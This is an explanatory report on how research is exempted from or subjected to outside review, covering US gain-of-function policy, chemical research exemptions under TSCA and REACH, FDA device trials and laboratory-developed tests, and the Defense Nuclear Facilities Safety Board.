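Biosafety committees mainly assess whether a laboratory can contain an organism, while a second layer of review covers whether anyone should create it at all. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Such work, often called gain-of-function research, may show which natural viruses are dangerous, but it also produces a virus that could escape or instructions that someone could copy.

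The government's first policy, in 2012, covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories that summer, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which its own reviewers examined such proposals before funding, but only those the funding agency referred to them. A 2024 policy widened the range of work under review and applied across the government. It was due to start on 6 May 2025 but barely took effect, because on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days.

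The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist vaccines. Research that could lead to one of them, with a likelihood that experts would call "non-trivial", counts as potential dangerous research and may still receive federal funding after review. The policy doesn't quantify "substantial" or "non-trivial", so deciding whether an experiment is banned or fundable requires judgement.

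The researcher makes that judgement first and attests to it in writing. For a potentially dangerous project, the researcher and a new institutional committee weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to change the experiment so that it cannot produce the banned result. A single review body for the whole government then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If a funded project becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The researcher and the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report the danger.

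The new institutional committee needs at least five experts without conflicts of interest. The policy only encourages institutions to include local residents, whereas a biosafety committee must have two outside members. However, federal agencies must check the researchers' statements, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. NIH has no comparable routine for biosafety committees.

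The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long opposed this research, welcomed the policy's breadth and, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, noted that it puts responsibility squarely on the researcher. Other specialists fear that the ban will weaken preparation for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The ban could plausibly both reduce danger and weaken preparation, since the same experiment can reveal a threat and create one.

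The new policy also requires institutions with federal life-science funding to look for dangerous work funded by others and report it every year. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and according to the policy, stopping the research everywhere would take a new law. The policy bans purely computational work, such as designing a new agent with software, only if it involves a country, institution or person listed as a concern.

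The policy is not yet fully working. One part gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH adopted the shorter deadline of 17 November, but Harvard Medical School's list showed no such guidance a week later. NIH had said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it identified as potentially dangerous in 2025 would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. The pause therefore also holds up projects that the new review body might have approved.

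## Research exemptions in chemical law since 1976

American biosafety rules apply mostly to recipients of federal research money. Chemical law applies to companies regardless of who funds the work, but it lets them make and study new substances with little outside scrutiny. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, after PCBs, a group of chemicals used mainly in electrical equipment, had spread through rivers, fish and human bodies. No law had required the makers of PCBs to have them examined first.

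Since July 1979, a company has had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical for commercial purposes. At first, the company could go ahead if the EPA did not act within that time. Since a 2016 amendment, it has had to wait for the EPA's decision.

The EPA had received more than 6,000 of these notices by April 1986, according to the Federal Register (1986), the US government's official journal. Reviewing every research sample would have added far more notices, mostly for compounds that chemists soon abandon, so Congress exempted small quantities made solely for research and development.

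### The conditions of the American exemption

A company can use the exemption without applying for it if it meets the conditions in section 720.36 of the EPA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exemption for research and development* (2024). It must keep within the limits on quantity and purpose, warn the people working with the substance of any health risk it has reason to suspect, and put a technically qualified person in charge.

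"Small quantities" means no more than the research reasonably needs, so the limit varies with the project. The EPA's *Exemptions for Research and Development and Test Marketing* (1986) suggested that one pound of a dye additive, 500 pounds of a resin and 80,000 barrels of shale oil (about 13 million litres) could all qualify. Everyone who commented on the point agreed with the EPA that no single figure would suit the whole industry. A drawback of this flexibility is that the company makes the first judgement about how much it needs.

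Whether a substance counts as "solely for research" depends on how people use it. Laboratory work and pilot plants qualify, and so do trial runs on full-scale commercial equipment if researchers monitor the tests and collect results. The company may sell the substance to others for their own research but, with a few exceptions, may not use any of it for another commercial purpose.

One of those exceptions covers finished articles. A manufacturer that tests a new pigment on a car may later sell the car without notifying the EPA, but not the paint itself. A new chemical can therefore reach the public before the EPA knows about it, although the agency tells manufacturers in the Federal Register notice to assess the risks before selling such articles.

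To decide whether a warning is necessary, the company reviews the information it already has: reports of people who reacted badly to the substance, suppliers' warnings, data on health and environmental effects, and material that accompanies certain EPA rules. It does not have to run new tests. This is a weak protection when a substance is new, because the company may have no information on which to base a warning.

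Laboratories can skip even this review if they follow prudent practices for substances of unknown toxicity. This is reasonable, since chemists who treat every unknown compound as dangerous have less need to know which ones are. Pilot plants must still do the review. They handle larger amounts, and the EPA noted that their workers may operate under looser controls.

The company can warn its own staff with labels, posted notices or letters. If it sends the substance to another firm, it must give the warning in writing and state that the substance is for research only. The supervisor needs enough training or experience to understand and reduce the risks, but need not hold a professional certificate or be in the room.

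Companies that use the research exemption must keep records for five years showing what information they reviewed and how they warned people or, for laboratories, which prudent practices they followed. A company that makes more than 100 kilograms of a substance in a year must also record what the substance is, as far as is known, the amount made and where it went. If the EPA questions the exemption, the company must prove that it qualified.

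The EPA excluded living microorganisms from these terms in 1986. A quantity limit does little to contain organisms that can multiply after release. Companies may now test certain listed microbes outdoors under a separate exemption, but must first send the EPA a signed certification stating the location, expected duration and planned start date, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities conducted outside a structure*.

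### Universities have a separate exclusion

A separate provision, section 720.30, excludes research by universities, government bodies and independent non-profit organisations from the notice system entirely, unless the work is for eventual commercial purposes. The conditions on warnings, supervision and records therefore do not apply to this research either. University chemists may still have duties under other laws, such as workplace safety laws.

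How research is funded can decide which provision applies. If a company pays a university under a contract that gives the company the patent rights, the EPA regards the work as commercial. If the company makes a gift and sets no limits on how the university uses the money or the results, the work is non-commercial.

Stix and colleagues appear to confuse the two provisions in their survey of hazardous industries. They attach the duties to assess health risks and warn people to "non-commercial" research, which they define using section 720.30. The regulations impose these duties on companies and exempt non-commercial research from them. The survey's broader point, that companies have duties before they sell a new chemical, still holds. But Stix and colleagues also describe the EPA as having oversight of this research, which overstates its role, because the agency normally receives no information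 about a project unless it requests it.

### When the EPA has to agree first

A company that wants to test-market a new chemical, to find out whether customers will buy it, needs the EPA's consent and must show that the test marketing will not present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for test marketing* requires the application to state the largest quantity the company will make, the most people who may receive the chemical, and the most who may be exposed to it, including how and for how long they may be exposed. The applicant must also explain how the test differs from research and from full-scale production.

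The EPA has 45 days to decide on a test-marketing application, and it publishes the result. In 1986 it noticed that some companies were filing these applications at the same time as the ordinary notice for the same chemical. It suspected that they wanted to get a 90-day review done in 45 days, and it warned that it would refuse applications with no genuine market test behind them.

The boundary between research and test marketing is somewhat unclear. The EPA's 1986 advice allowed panels of consumers to try a new chemical as research if a qualified person supervised them and they received the same protection as laboratory workers. The EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, last updated in December 2025, rules out any distribution to consumers, yet refers readers to the 1986 advice. A cautious company would ask the EPA before recruiting a panel.

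Pesticides have their own rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) presumes that laboratory, greenhouse and small field tests do not need an experimental use permit. The usual limits are 10 acres of land for each pest or, according to the EPA, one acre of water. Testers must not expect any pest-control benefit from the pesticide. They must destroy any food crops involved or feed them only to experimental animals, unless the EPA has set a permitted residue level or waived the need for one.

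Trials above those limits need a permit from the EPA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a company may sell or distribute the pesticide only through participants in the trial, who may use it only at the agreed sites. The EPA must publish each permit with the active ingredient, quantity, acreage and location, so neighbours can find out about the trial.

A fixed limit is easier to enforce than "small quantities", but it can make research less reliable. According to a proposal to SFIREG, a group of state pesticide officials, 10 acres was too little to test potato pesticides applied through commercial irrigation equipment. Researchers had to simulate the irrigation on small plots, which might not give the same results. The proposal was to allow up to 250 acres per state each year, with state permits instead of federal ones.

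### The European exemptions

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, dates from 2006. It requires a company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance in a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The threshold applies to the whole company, not to each laboratory. A company below it does not have to register the substance, whether it is for research or for sale.

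REACH has a category for scientific research that uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. According to ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017), this means limiting people's exposure and releases to the environment, for example by admitting only qualified staff and collecting the waste. Such research is exempt from registration, from REACH's bans and restrictions, and from the requirement to obtain authorisation for certain very hazardous substances. A laboratory that sends a hazardous sample to another laboratory must still classify and label it, however small the sample.

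Larger development projects can use a second exemption, for "product and process orientated research and development". It covers trials in a pilot plant or on a production line that develop a manufacturing process or test possible uses. The company pays a fee and sends ECHA its own identity, the substance's identity, hazard classification and estimated quantity, and a list of the customers taking part. The company can start once ECHA confirms the file is complete, or after two weeks if ECHA raises no objection.

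ECHA uses the two weeks to check that the file is complete, not to judge whether the trial is safe, but it may impose conditions at any time. It can require that only the company's staff and those of listed customers handle the substance, under reasonably controlled conditions, and that none of it reaches the public, even inside a finished article. Unlike an American manufacturer, a European one using this exemption may not sell the car with the test pigment.

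The exemption covers any quantity that the research needs. It lasts five years, and ECHA can extend it by up to five more, or up to ten if the substance is used only to develop medicines or never goes on the market. A company that never puts a substance on the market could therefore experiment with it for up to 15 years without registering it. The company must justify an extension with a research programme, and ECHA consults the national authorities where the work takes place. When the exemption ends, the company must register the substance or collect any that remains for disposal.

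### Two hundred kilograms

Suppose a firm makes 200 kilograms of a new industrial chemical in one year. It uses 5 kilograms in the laboratory and 45 on a pilot line, and sends the remaining 150 to its own factory. The table lists a monitored trial in the factory separately from ordinary production there because American law treats them differently.

| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
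| Laboratory, 5 kg | No notice; the firm documents its prudent practices | No registration |
| Pilot line, 45 kg | No notice; the firm reviews known risks, warns workers and provides supervision | No registration |
| Factory trial, 150 kg | Same as the pilot line | No registration |
| Ordinary production, 150 kg | Notice and EPA decision first | No registration |

The American research exemption ends when a firm begins using the chemical to make its goods, even if it never sells the chemical itself. Before production begins, the firm has to file the ordinary notice, or a shorter one that the EPA accepts for low volumes. A factory trial and ordinary production may involve the same workers, machines and quantity, and differ only in purpose and monitoring. That distinction is even harder to draw for an AI system that its developer uses internally.

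If the firm made all 200 kilograms intending to use 150 in production, it did not make the chemical solely for research, so the exemption never applied to the batch. If it made the whole batch for trials and had some left, it could burn the surplus as fuel or turn it into other chemicals without a notice. But it would have to show that it had made no more than the research needed, which would be difficult with three-quarters of the batch left over.

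In Europe the scientific research exemption also ends when ordinary production starts, but this hardly affects the firm, which makes far less than one tonne a year and so still does not have to register. REACH's restrictions and authorisation rules would apply from then on if they covered the chemical. At larger volumes, registration depends partly on what the chemical is used for. In ECHA's example, a company makes 11 tonnes a year, notifies 2 tonnes as product and process research and registers the other 9.

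American law exempts research mainly according to its purpose, which the company itself describes. REACH bases its exemption first on weight, which is easier to measure but does not reflect toxicity, so a very poisonous substance is exempt from registration at the same tonnage as a harmless one.

### Who would notice a breach

The EPA receives no filing that shows how many companies use the research exemption, or for what. One of the agency's reporting rules for chemical manufacturers also leaves out those that make a substance only for research, according to the eCFR. An inspector can ask for a company's records during a visit, but needs a reason to visit that company. A company that moved from trials to production without filing the required notice would not have to send the EPA anything else that revealed the change.

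Any count of known violations would therefore be as ambiguous as the Pentagon's removal rates. The pesticide and test-marketing rules at least give officials a list of projects they can check.

Europe's product and process exemption also lets regulators monitor the companies that use it. ECHA tells the national authorities about each notification and can require companies to report how much of a substance they made, used, lost and threw away. If a company ignores a request for information, ECHA refers the matter to national enforcers. Outsiders learn much less, because ECHA and the national authorities must keep the notifications confidential.

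The terms of the American research exemption have changed little in forty years. The 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations lists one amendment to section 720.36 since 1986, made in 2022. In December 2025 the EPA was still telling companies that they did not need to apply for it.

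## Investigational medical devices and in-house tests since 1976

American chemical companies decide for themselves whether a project counts as research, and usually nobody checks. A company that wants to try a new medical device on people first judges how dangerous the device is, but a review board has to agree before the trial starts.

Until 1976 the FDA could do little about a dangerous device before it went on sale. In the early 1970s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device worn in the womb, injured thousands of American women, many of them through infections. In May 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which require makers of the riskiest new devices to get FDA approval before selling them.

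A company cannot show that a heart valve works without putting it into patients, but it normally may not ship the valve until it has shown that. An investigational device exemption (IDE) solves this by letting the company ship an unapproved device for a trial and releasing it from most duties of product law. The rules, set out in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, date from 1980 and are meant to give researchers "optimum freedom" as far as public health and ethics allow.

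### The significant-risk test

The FDA normally reviews a device trial in advance only if the device poses a significant risk. Whether a study needs the agency's approval before it starts therefore depends mainly on the significant-risk determination, the decision about whether the device poses such a risk.

Three kinds of device meet the definition if they could seriously harm a subject: implants, devices meant to support or sustain life, and devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease or otherwise protecting health. Because a further clause adds any other device that could seriously harm a subject, the three categories are mainly a guide for reviewers. The classification depends on whether the device has a "potential for serious risk", and the regulations do not define how likely or how grave the harm must be.

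A device can pose a significant risk without touching anyone, because the definition of a subject includes any person whose blood or tissue sample researchers test with the device. For example, an experimental cancer test could pose such a risk if a wrong result led a doctor to withhold treatment. Most of the rules do not apply to a noninvasive diagnostic test if, among other conditions, doctors confirm each diagnosis by an established method.

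Stanford University's *Medical Devices* warns researchers not to confuse "nonsignificant risk" with "minimal risk", a much lower standard that review boards use for harmless studies. A device can hurt people, though not seriously, and still count as nonsignificant risk.

For example, Definitive Healthcare, a company that sells health-care data, lists the hydrocephalus shunt as a significant-risk device and the Foley catheter as a nonsignificant-risk one, though both are tubes that drain fluid from the body.

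A shunt carries excess fluid away from the brain. It usually stays in the body for years, so it is an implant, which the regulations define as a device that remains in a body cavity for 30 days or more. If a new design blocks, the pressure on the brain can kill the patient. The shunt meets the definition of a significant-risk device as an implant, and probably as a treatment too, so its maker must apply to the FDA.

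A Foley catheter drains urine from the bladder and often stays in for only a few days. In that case it is not an implant, unless the FDA decides to treat it as one. It can cause an infection, which doctors can usually cure. A company could reasonably argue that a version with a softer tip poses no significant risk.

The answer would be less clear if researchers wanted to leave the same catheter in for six weeks or take samples of bladder tissue to study its effects. Michigan State University tells its review board to consider the proposed use of a device and any additional procedures in the study, as well as the device itself, so lists of examples are only a starting point.

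### Who decides, and what follows

The sponsor, the company or institution that initiates the trial, first judges whether the risk is significant. If it thinks so, it applies to the FDA. If not, it briefly explains its reasoning to the review board. If the board disagrees, the sponsor cannot start the trial without going to the FDA. The FDA can also overrule them both and require the sponsor to apply.

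When the sponsor and the board agree that the risk is not significant, however, the law treats the study as if the FDA had approved it. The sponsor files no application, so the FDA may not know that there is a decision it could overrule.

| | Significant risk | Nonsignificant risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree before the trial | Review board and FDA | Review board |
| What the FDA receives beforehand | Full application | Nothing |
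| Wait for the FDA | Up to 30 days, if it does not object | None |
| Duties during the trial | All the IDE rules | Labelling, consent, monitoring, some records and reports, no promotion |

The full application analyses the risks to subjects, describes how the company makes the device, and reports all earlier tests, including unfavourable results that were never published. It must also name every review board that the sponsor has asked or will ask to review the study, and certify what each has decided, so that the FDA can see whether any board has already refused approval.

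The regulations use the word "approval", but a device trial may start after 30 days if the FDA does not respond, much as a drug trial may. The FDA may reject any device study that it considers scientifically unsound, whereas poor design alone justifies a clinical hold on a drug trial only from phase 2.

Engineers often improve a device while a trial is running. A sponsor with an IDE may make changes that do not significantly alter the design if it notifies the FDA within five working days. The sponsor again makes the first judgment about what is significant, but it must explain its reasoning to the agency.

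If a device causes unexpected serious harm, the sponsor must evaluate the case immediately, even in a nonsignificant-risk study. If it finds the risk to subjects unreasonable, it must stop the affected work within five working days of that finding and within 15 working days of first learning of the harm. The 15-day limit gives sponsors less room to delay a decision than the drug reporting rules do.

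A device company has less financial reason than a drug company to finish a trial quickly, because it may charge enough for the device during the trial to recover its research, development and manufacturing costs. But it may not promote the device or unduly prolong the trial. The FDA generally does not reveal that an investigational device exemption (IDE) exists until it approves the device for sale, unless someone has already made the exemption public.

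### An invented device and three review boards

In 2008, GAO investigators tested how carefully review boards check what sponsors tell them. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described the results to a House subcommittee. The investigators invented a company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators then sent a deliberately vague trial plan to three independent boards, which are private bodies outside the sponsor's organisation.

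One board asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could understand. After receiving it, the board voted unanimously to approve the trial and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The members had not seen the animal studies mentioned in the plan. The investigators had told them that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody searched the FDA's online database, which would have shown no such clearance.

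The investigators' false claim that the FDA had cleared the device was well chosen. When the FDA has cleared a device as equivalent to an older one and researchers use it for its cleared purpose, most of the IDE rules do not apply to the study. The board accepted the claim as proof that it did not need to assess the risk any further.

The other two boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. The investigators withdrew the plan from both. An employee of one board later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the riskiest thing he had ever seen at that board. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

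ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that approved the trial as Coast IRB of Colorado. Coast responded that it had relied on its members' professional credentials and was reforming its whole review process. In April 2009 it announced it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

Three boards are too few to show how many others would have approved the trial, and GAO had picked these three partly because they required less paperwork at the start. The test also involved fraud, so it is weak evidence of how often honest sponsors underrate a risk. But it does show a weakness in the division of labour between the boards and the FDA. The FDA could have recognised a false claim about its own records at once, yet it had no part in the decision because the board had accepted the claim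 that kept the study from reaching it.

Letting sponsors choose their reviewer makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one board in five would approve a certain bad plan. A sponsor that asks one board at random has a 20 per cent chance of approval, but a sponsor that tries up to five boards has a 67 per cent chance. The rules partly block this tactic, because a board's finding of significant risk sends the sponsor to the FDA. But a sponsor can withdraw before the board makes a finding, as GAO's investigators did. If a later board then accepts the device as a nonsignificant risk, the FDA never receives the list of boards that the sponsor tried.

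GAO also invented a fake review board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new clinic for an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five others enquired about its services. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added the fake board to its public register. At the time, HHS received about 300 registrations a month and a similar number of applications from research organisations, and three employees handled them without checking whether the information was true.

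HHS officials told GAO that more checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because a fraud would probably be discovered when the organisation applied for federal research money. A company that pays for its own trials would not be caught this way. Since July 2009, boards that review trials of FDA-regulated products have also had to register, which gives the FDA a list it previously lacked. Registration does not guarantee a board's quality, since GAO had registered its fake board without difficulty.

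### Tests that stay in one laboratory

People disputed for decades whether a hospital laboratory makes a medical device when it designs a blood test and runs it on its own patients, without shipping it to anyone. The Congressional Research Service (2025) concluded that a March 2025 court ruling has in practice removed most if not all such tests from FDA regulation.

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, selling the results rather than a kit. The Congressional Research Service gives some COVID-19 tests, genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening as examples.

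After 1976 the FDA maintained that in-house tests were devices but chose not to enforce the device rules against them, a policy known as enforcement discretion. It concentrated on test kits instead. Laboratories that ran in-house tests had to comply with a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which expanded a 1967 law. Under CLIA, the agency that runs Medicare certifies laboratories or accepts accreditation from approved bodies. Laboratories need qualified staff and quality controls, and must show several times a year that their tests give correct results.

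The difference matters most when the tests are alike. Suppose one company sells a cancer test kit to 100 hospitals, and another runs the same test in its own laboratory on samples from 100 hospitals. A wrong result does the same harm in both cases, but the kit maker may need FDA clearance or approval before its first sale, while the laboratory's main duties concern how it is run.

By 2023 the FDA thought its old policy no longer suited in-house tests. According to Cooley's *Proposed Rule on Laboratory Developed Tests Takes Center Stage* (2023), the agency pointed out that large companies now made the tests in high volume for patients across the country, often with complex software, and that many worked the same way as commercial kits. Exponent, a consulting firm, quotes the FDA's claim that growing evidence showed that some in-house tests were inaccurate or performed worse than tests the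 agency had authorised.

In 2022 the Senate put a bill to regulate both kits and in-house tests into a larger FDA package, but Congress left it out of the final law. The FDA then acted without new legislation, issuing a rule in May 2024 that added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. It planned to phase in the device rules over about four years, starting with the requirement to report harm. Under the FDA's *Definitions and General Oversight*, laboratories that tested their own experimental diagnostics on people would have had to follow the IDE rules from 6 May 2026.

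### Why the court struck down the rule

The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology led separate lawsuits against the rule. On 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas decided both cases in their favour. It held that an in-house test is a service that a laboratory performs for a doctor, and that the FDA's statute covers only physical goods.

The court began with the statutory definition of a device, which lists an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent, or "other similar or related ...". Because most of these words plainly refer to objects, the court read "apparatus" and "contrivance" as referring to objects too, and limited the final phrase to similar objects. It also noted that the statute deals with devices that enter interstate commerce and that a "manufacturer" ordinarily makes physical things.

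Finally, the court looked at CLIA, which Congress strengthened in 1988. Congress's records of that change often mentioned overlap with Medicare and state rules but not with the FDA. The judge took this as a sign that Congress had given laboratories their own regulator and had not expected the FDA to regulate them too.

The FDA had argued that a laboratory test meets the definition of a device because it is a system of instruments, reagents and similar articles intended for diagnosing disease. This argument has some force, because a laboratory does assemble physical parts into something that works much like a kit. The court answered that a service does not become a device just because a laboratory uses tools to provide it.

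The government did not appeal (Levenson, 2025), and in September 2025 the FDA deleted the added words. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimated that removing the rule would save about $1.4 billion a year and forgo about $3.7 billion in benefits, in 2024 dollars. The estimates ranged from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion for savings and from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion for forgone benefits. Because these ranges overlap, the FDA accepted that the country might be better off without the rule. The estimates left out any effect on innovation and played no part in the decision to delete the words, since the court had already struck down the rule.

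### Should in-house use escape product law?

The laboratories' case is strongest for a hospital that develops a test for its own patients. Its doctors know who made the test and can ask about an unexpected result. For a rare disease there may be no commercial kit, because no manufacturer expects to sell enough of them. A hospital that had to put its own test through a full product review might give it up. Laboratories also argue that they already have a federal regulator, so a second one would add cost and delay.

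Supporters of the FDA's rule argue that patients cannot tell an in-house test from a kit and suffer equally if either is wrong. Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Amici Curiae* backed the FDA in court on behalf of several groups, including the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm and an association of cancer doctors. Cancer patients have a particular interest in the rule because a test may determine their treatment.

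When a laboratory runs its own diagnostic test, it keeps the equipment, but the result goes to a patient outside the laboratory. A laboratory that serves the whole country can spread one error as widely as a kit maker can. The usual reason for leaving a company's own equipment out of product law therefore does not fit these tests. That reason is that the company bears much of the risk itself. A factory that builds a bad machine for its own use loses production, and workplace law protects its staff.

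This supports some review of individual tests, but not necessarily the 2024 rule. Lawmakers could require review only for tests that guide serious treatment decisions, or only for tests performed above a certain volume, and exempt the hospital with a rare-disease test. The court did not have to consider such options because it was interpreting the existing statute.

The ruling also leaves unclear which tests it covers. The court described a laboratory-developed test as the work of a single laboratory, but Rubrum Advising's *A Court Vacates the LDT Rule, But Questions Remain for Test Developers* points out that several businesses often share the development. If one company designs a test and another runs it, they may not know whether it still counts as laboratory-developed. Congress could settle this by defining the tests and naming their regulator, but bills to do so in three successive Congresses,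 from 2019 to 2024, did not become law.

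## Outside safety oversight of the secret US weapons complex since 1988

The plants that built American nuclear weapons had almost no outside safety oversight until 1988. The Department of Energy owned them, hired the contractors that ran them and judged whether they were safe, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done before it. Much of the work was secret, so people living nearby could do little to check the department's judgement.

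In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a small agency whose staff can enter the plants and read classified documents. The Board advises the Department of Energy but cannot fine it or close a building. The Energy Secretary must answer the Board's formal recommendations in writing.

### Why Congress sent in outsiders

During the Cold War the government kept independent overseers away from its nuclear weapons plants to make as many weapons as possible, according to Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). AllGov's profile *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* describes environmental and health problems that built up over 40 years at sites from Washington State to South Carolina. In the 1980s journalists reported contaminated air, soil and water, as well as safety violations involving radioactive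 materials, and Congress began to investigate.

By 1988, the reactors that made plutonium and tritium for the weapons were decades old. Accidents at two civilian plants, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had also made the public less trusting of official assurances. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), lawmakers came to doubt that the Department of Energy could keep its plants safe without outside oversight. GAO suggests that Congress was in effect acknowledging that internal overseers might sacrifice safety for production.

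Congress gave the weapons plants weaker outside oversight than commercial reactors, which need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Secretary remains both "operator and regulator" of the plants under the statute, as quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), but an outside body now monitors how the Department regulates itself.

### How the Board works

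The President nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Board has a staff of about 110, roughly two-thirds in technical posts, and oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites write weekly reports, and engineers write monthly reports on the other five.

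The Department and its contractors must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse access to an individual who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The Board may not publish information that the law protects. This lets a few cleared outsiders examine secret information and report their conclusions to the public.

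The Board can also investigate complaints from workers. In October 2025, it identified 19 possible improvements after allegations about the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

The Board gives most of its advice in letters. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent 20 letters with technical reports, and half of them required the Department to reply with a report or briefing. One concerned a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina, whose designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation. The Board pointed out that the Department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption.

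A formal recommendation is the Board's strongest tool. In making one, the Board must assess the risk and whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. It publishes the recommendation for comment, and the Secretary then accepts or rejects it in writing. If the Secretary accepts, the Department writes an implementation plan with deadlines. The Board reports to Congress each year on its recommendations and any remaining safety problems.

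### What the Board may not examine

The statute excludes naval reactors, the transport of nuclear explosives and materials, and facilities that do no defence work. It also excludes "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons", so the Board does not judge whether a warhead's design could let it explode by accident.

The exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the next sentence of the statute gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work. In the Board's view, that work includes overseeing how people assemble, dismantle and test weapons. Technicians at Pantex, for example, use electrical testers on nuclear explosives, and a stray current from a faulty tester could be dangerous. The Board does not assess the warhead's design, but it needs some information about the warhead to judge whether the tester is safe.

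The limit on transport has also been open to interpretation. The Board's most recent recommendation, issued in January 2024, concerned moving radioactive materials within Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

### A rejected recommendation and an accepted one

Recommendation 2019-2 concerned the buildings at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Board worried that a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose workers in nearby buildings to a significant radiation dose. The Department rejected the recommendation, as the law allows.

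In October 2023 the Board required the Department to report every year on its progress in upgrading the tritium buildings' safety systems. The report due on 4 April 2026 had not arrived when the Board wrote to Congress on 10 July (DNFSB 2026).

The Secretary accepted Recommendation 2020-1, on the Department's nuclear safety rules, in 2021, and the Department committed to a list of improvements. Some of these were overdue by January 2026, and in the first half of that year the Department delivered none of the outstanding items on any accepted recommendation. Recommendation 2020-1 remains open.

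According to the older AllGov profile, the Department had never formally rejected a Board recommendation. That record may overstate the Board's influence, because a Secretary can accept a recommendation in a public letter and then let the work fall behind schedule, which attracts much less attention than a refusal.

### The dispute over Order 140.1

In May 2018 the Department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the Board. According to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*, the order sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, who run the plants and know them best.

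At the Board's public hearing that August, its staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information, including material on a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and on safety problems at the laboratory's plutonium facility (Insurance Journal, 2018). Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

In a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April, the Board said the order let the Department decide what access the Board needed and withheld drafts and internal deliberations (DNFSB, 2026). Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year, which limited the Secretary's power to refuse access and confirmed that the Board may see deliberative documents. According to the Board, GAO later concluded that the Department had been wrong to claim the decision for itself, and that even the old law had not excluded drafts from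 the Board's access.

The Department replaced the order with a revised version, 140.1A. In February 2022, at Congress's request, the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on how access should work.

The Board had internal problems during the dispute. Two assessments in 2018, by the National Academy of Public Administration and the Board's inspector general, blamed a divisive relationship among the members for low morale and weaker performance. According to Barber's *DNFSB chair, members 'undermined' first exec director for safety watchdog*, the inspector general later reported that the chair had repeatedly undermined the Board's first executive director. By September 2025 the Board had carried out 36 of the 41 reforms that auditors had recommended. That is a good record on management, but it does not measure whether the plants became safer.

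### How much the Board has changed

*U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) quotes a letter in which the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of advocacy groups, claimed that the Board's recommendations had saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents and by giving the Department grounds to modify facilities or not build them. The savings from facility changes are easier to believe without further evidence because cancelled buildings, unlike prevented accidents, leave a record.

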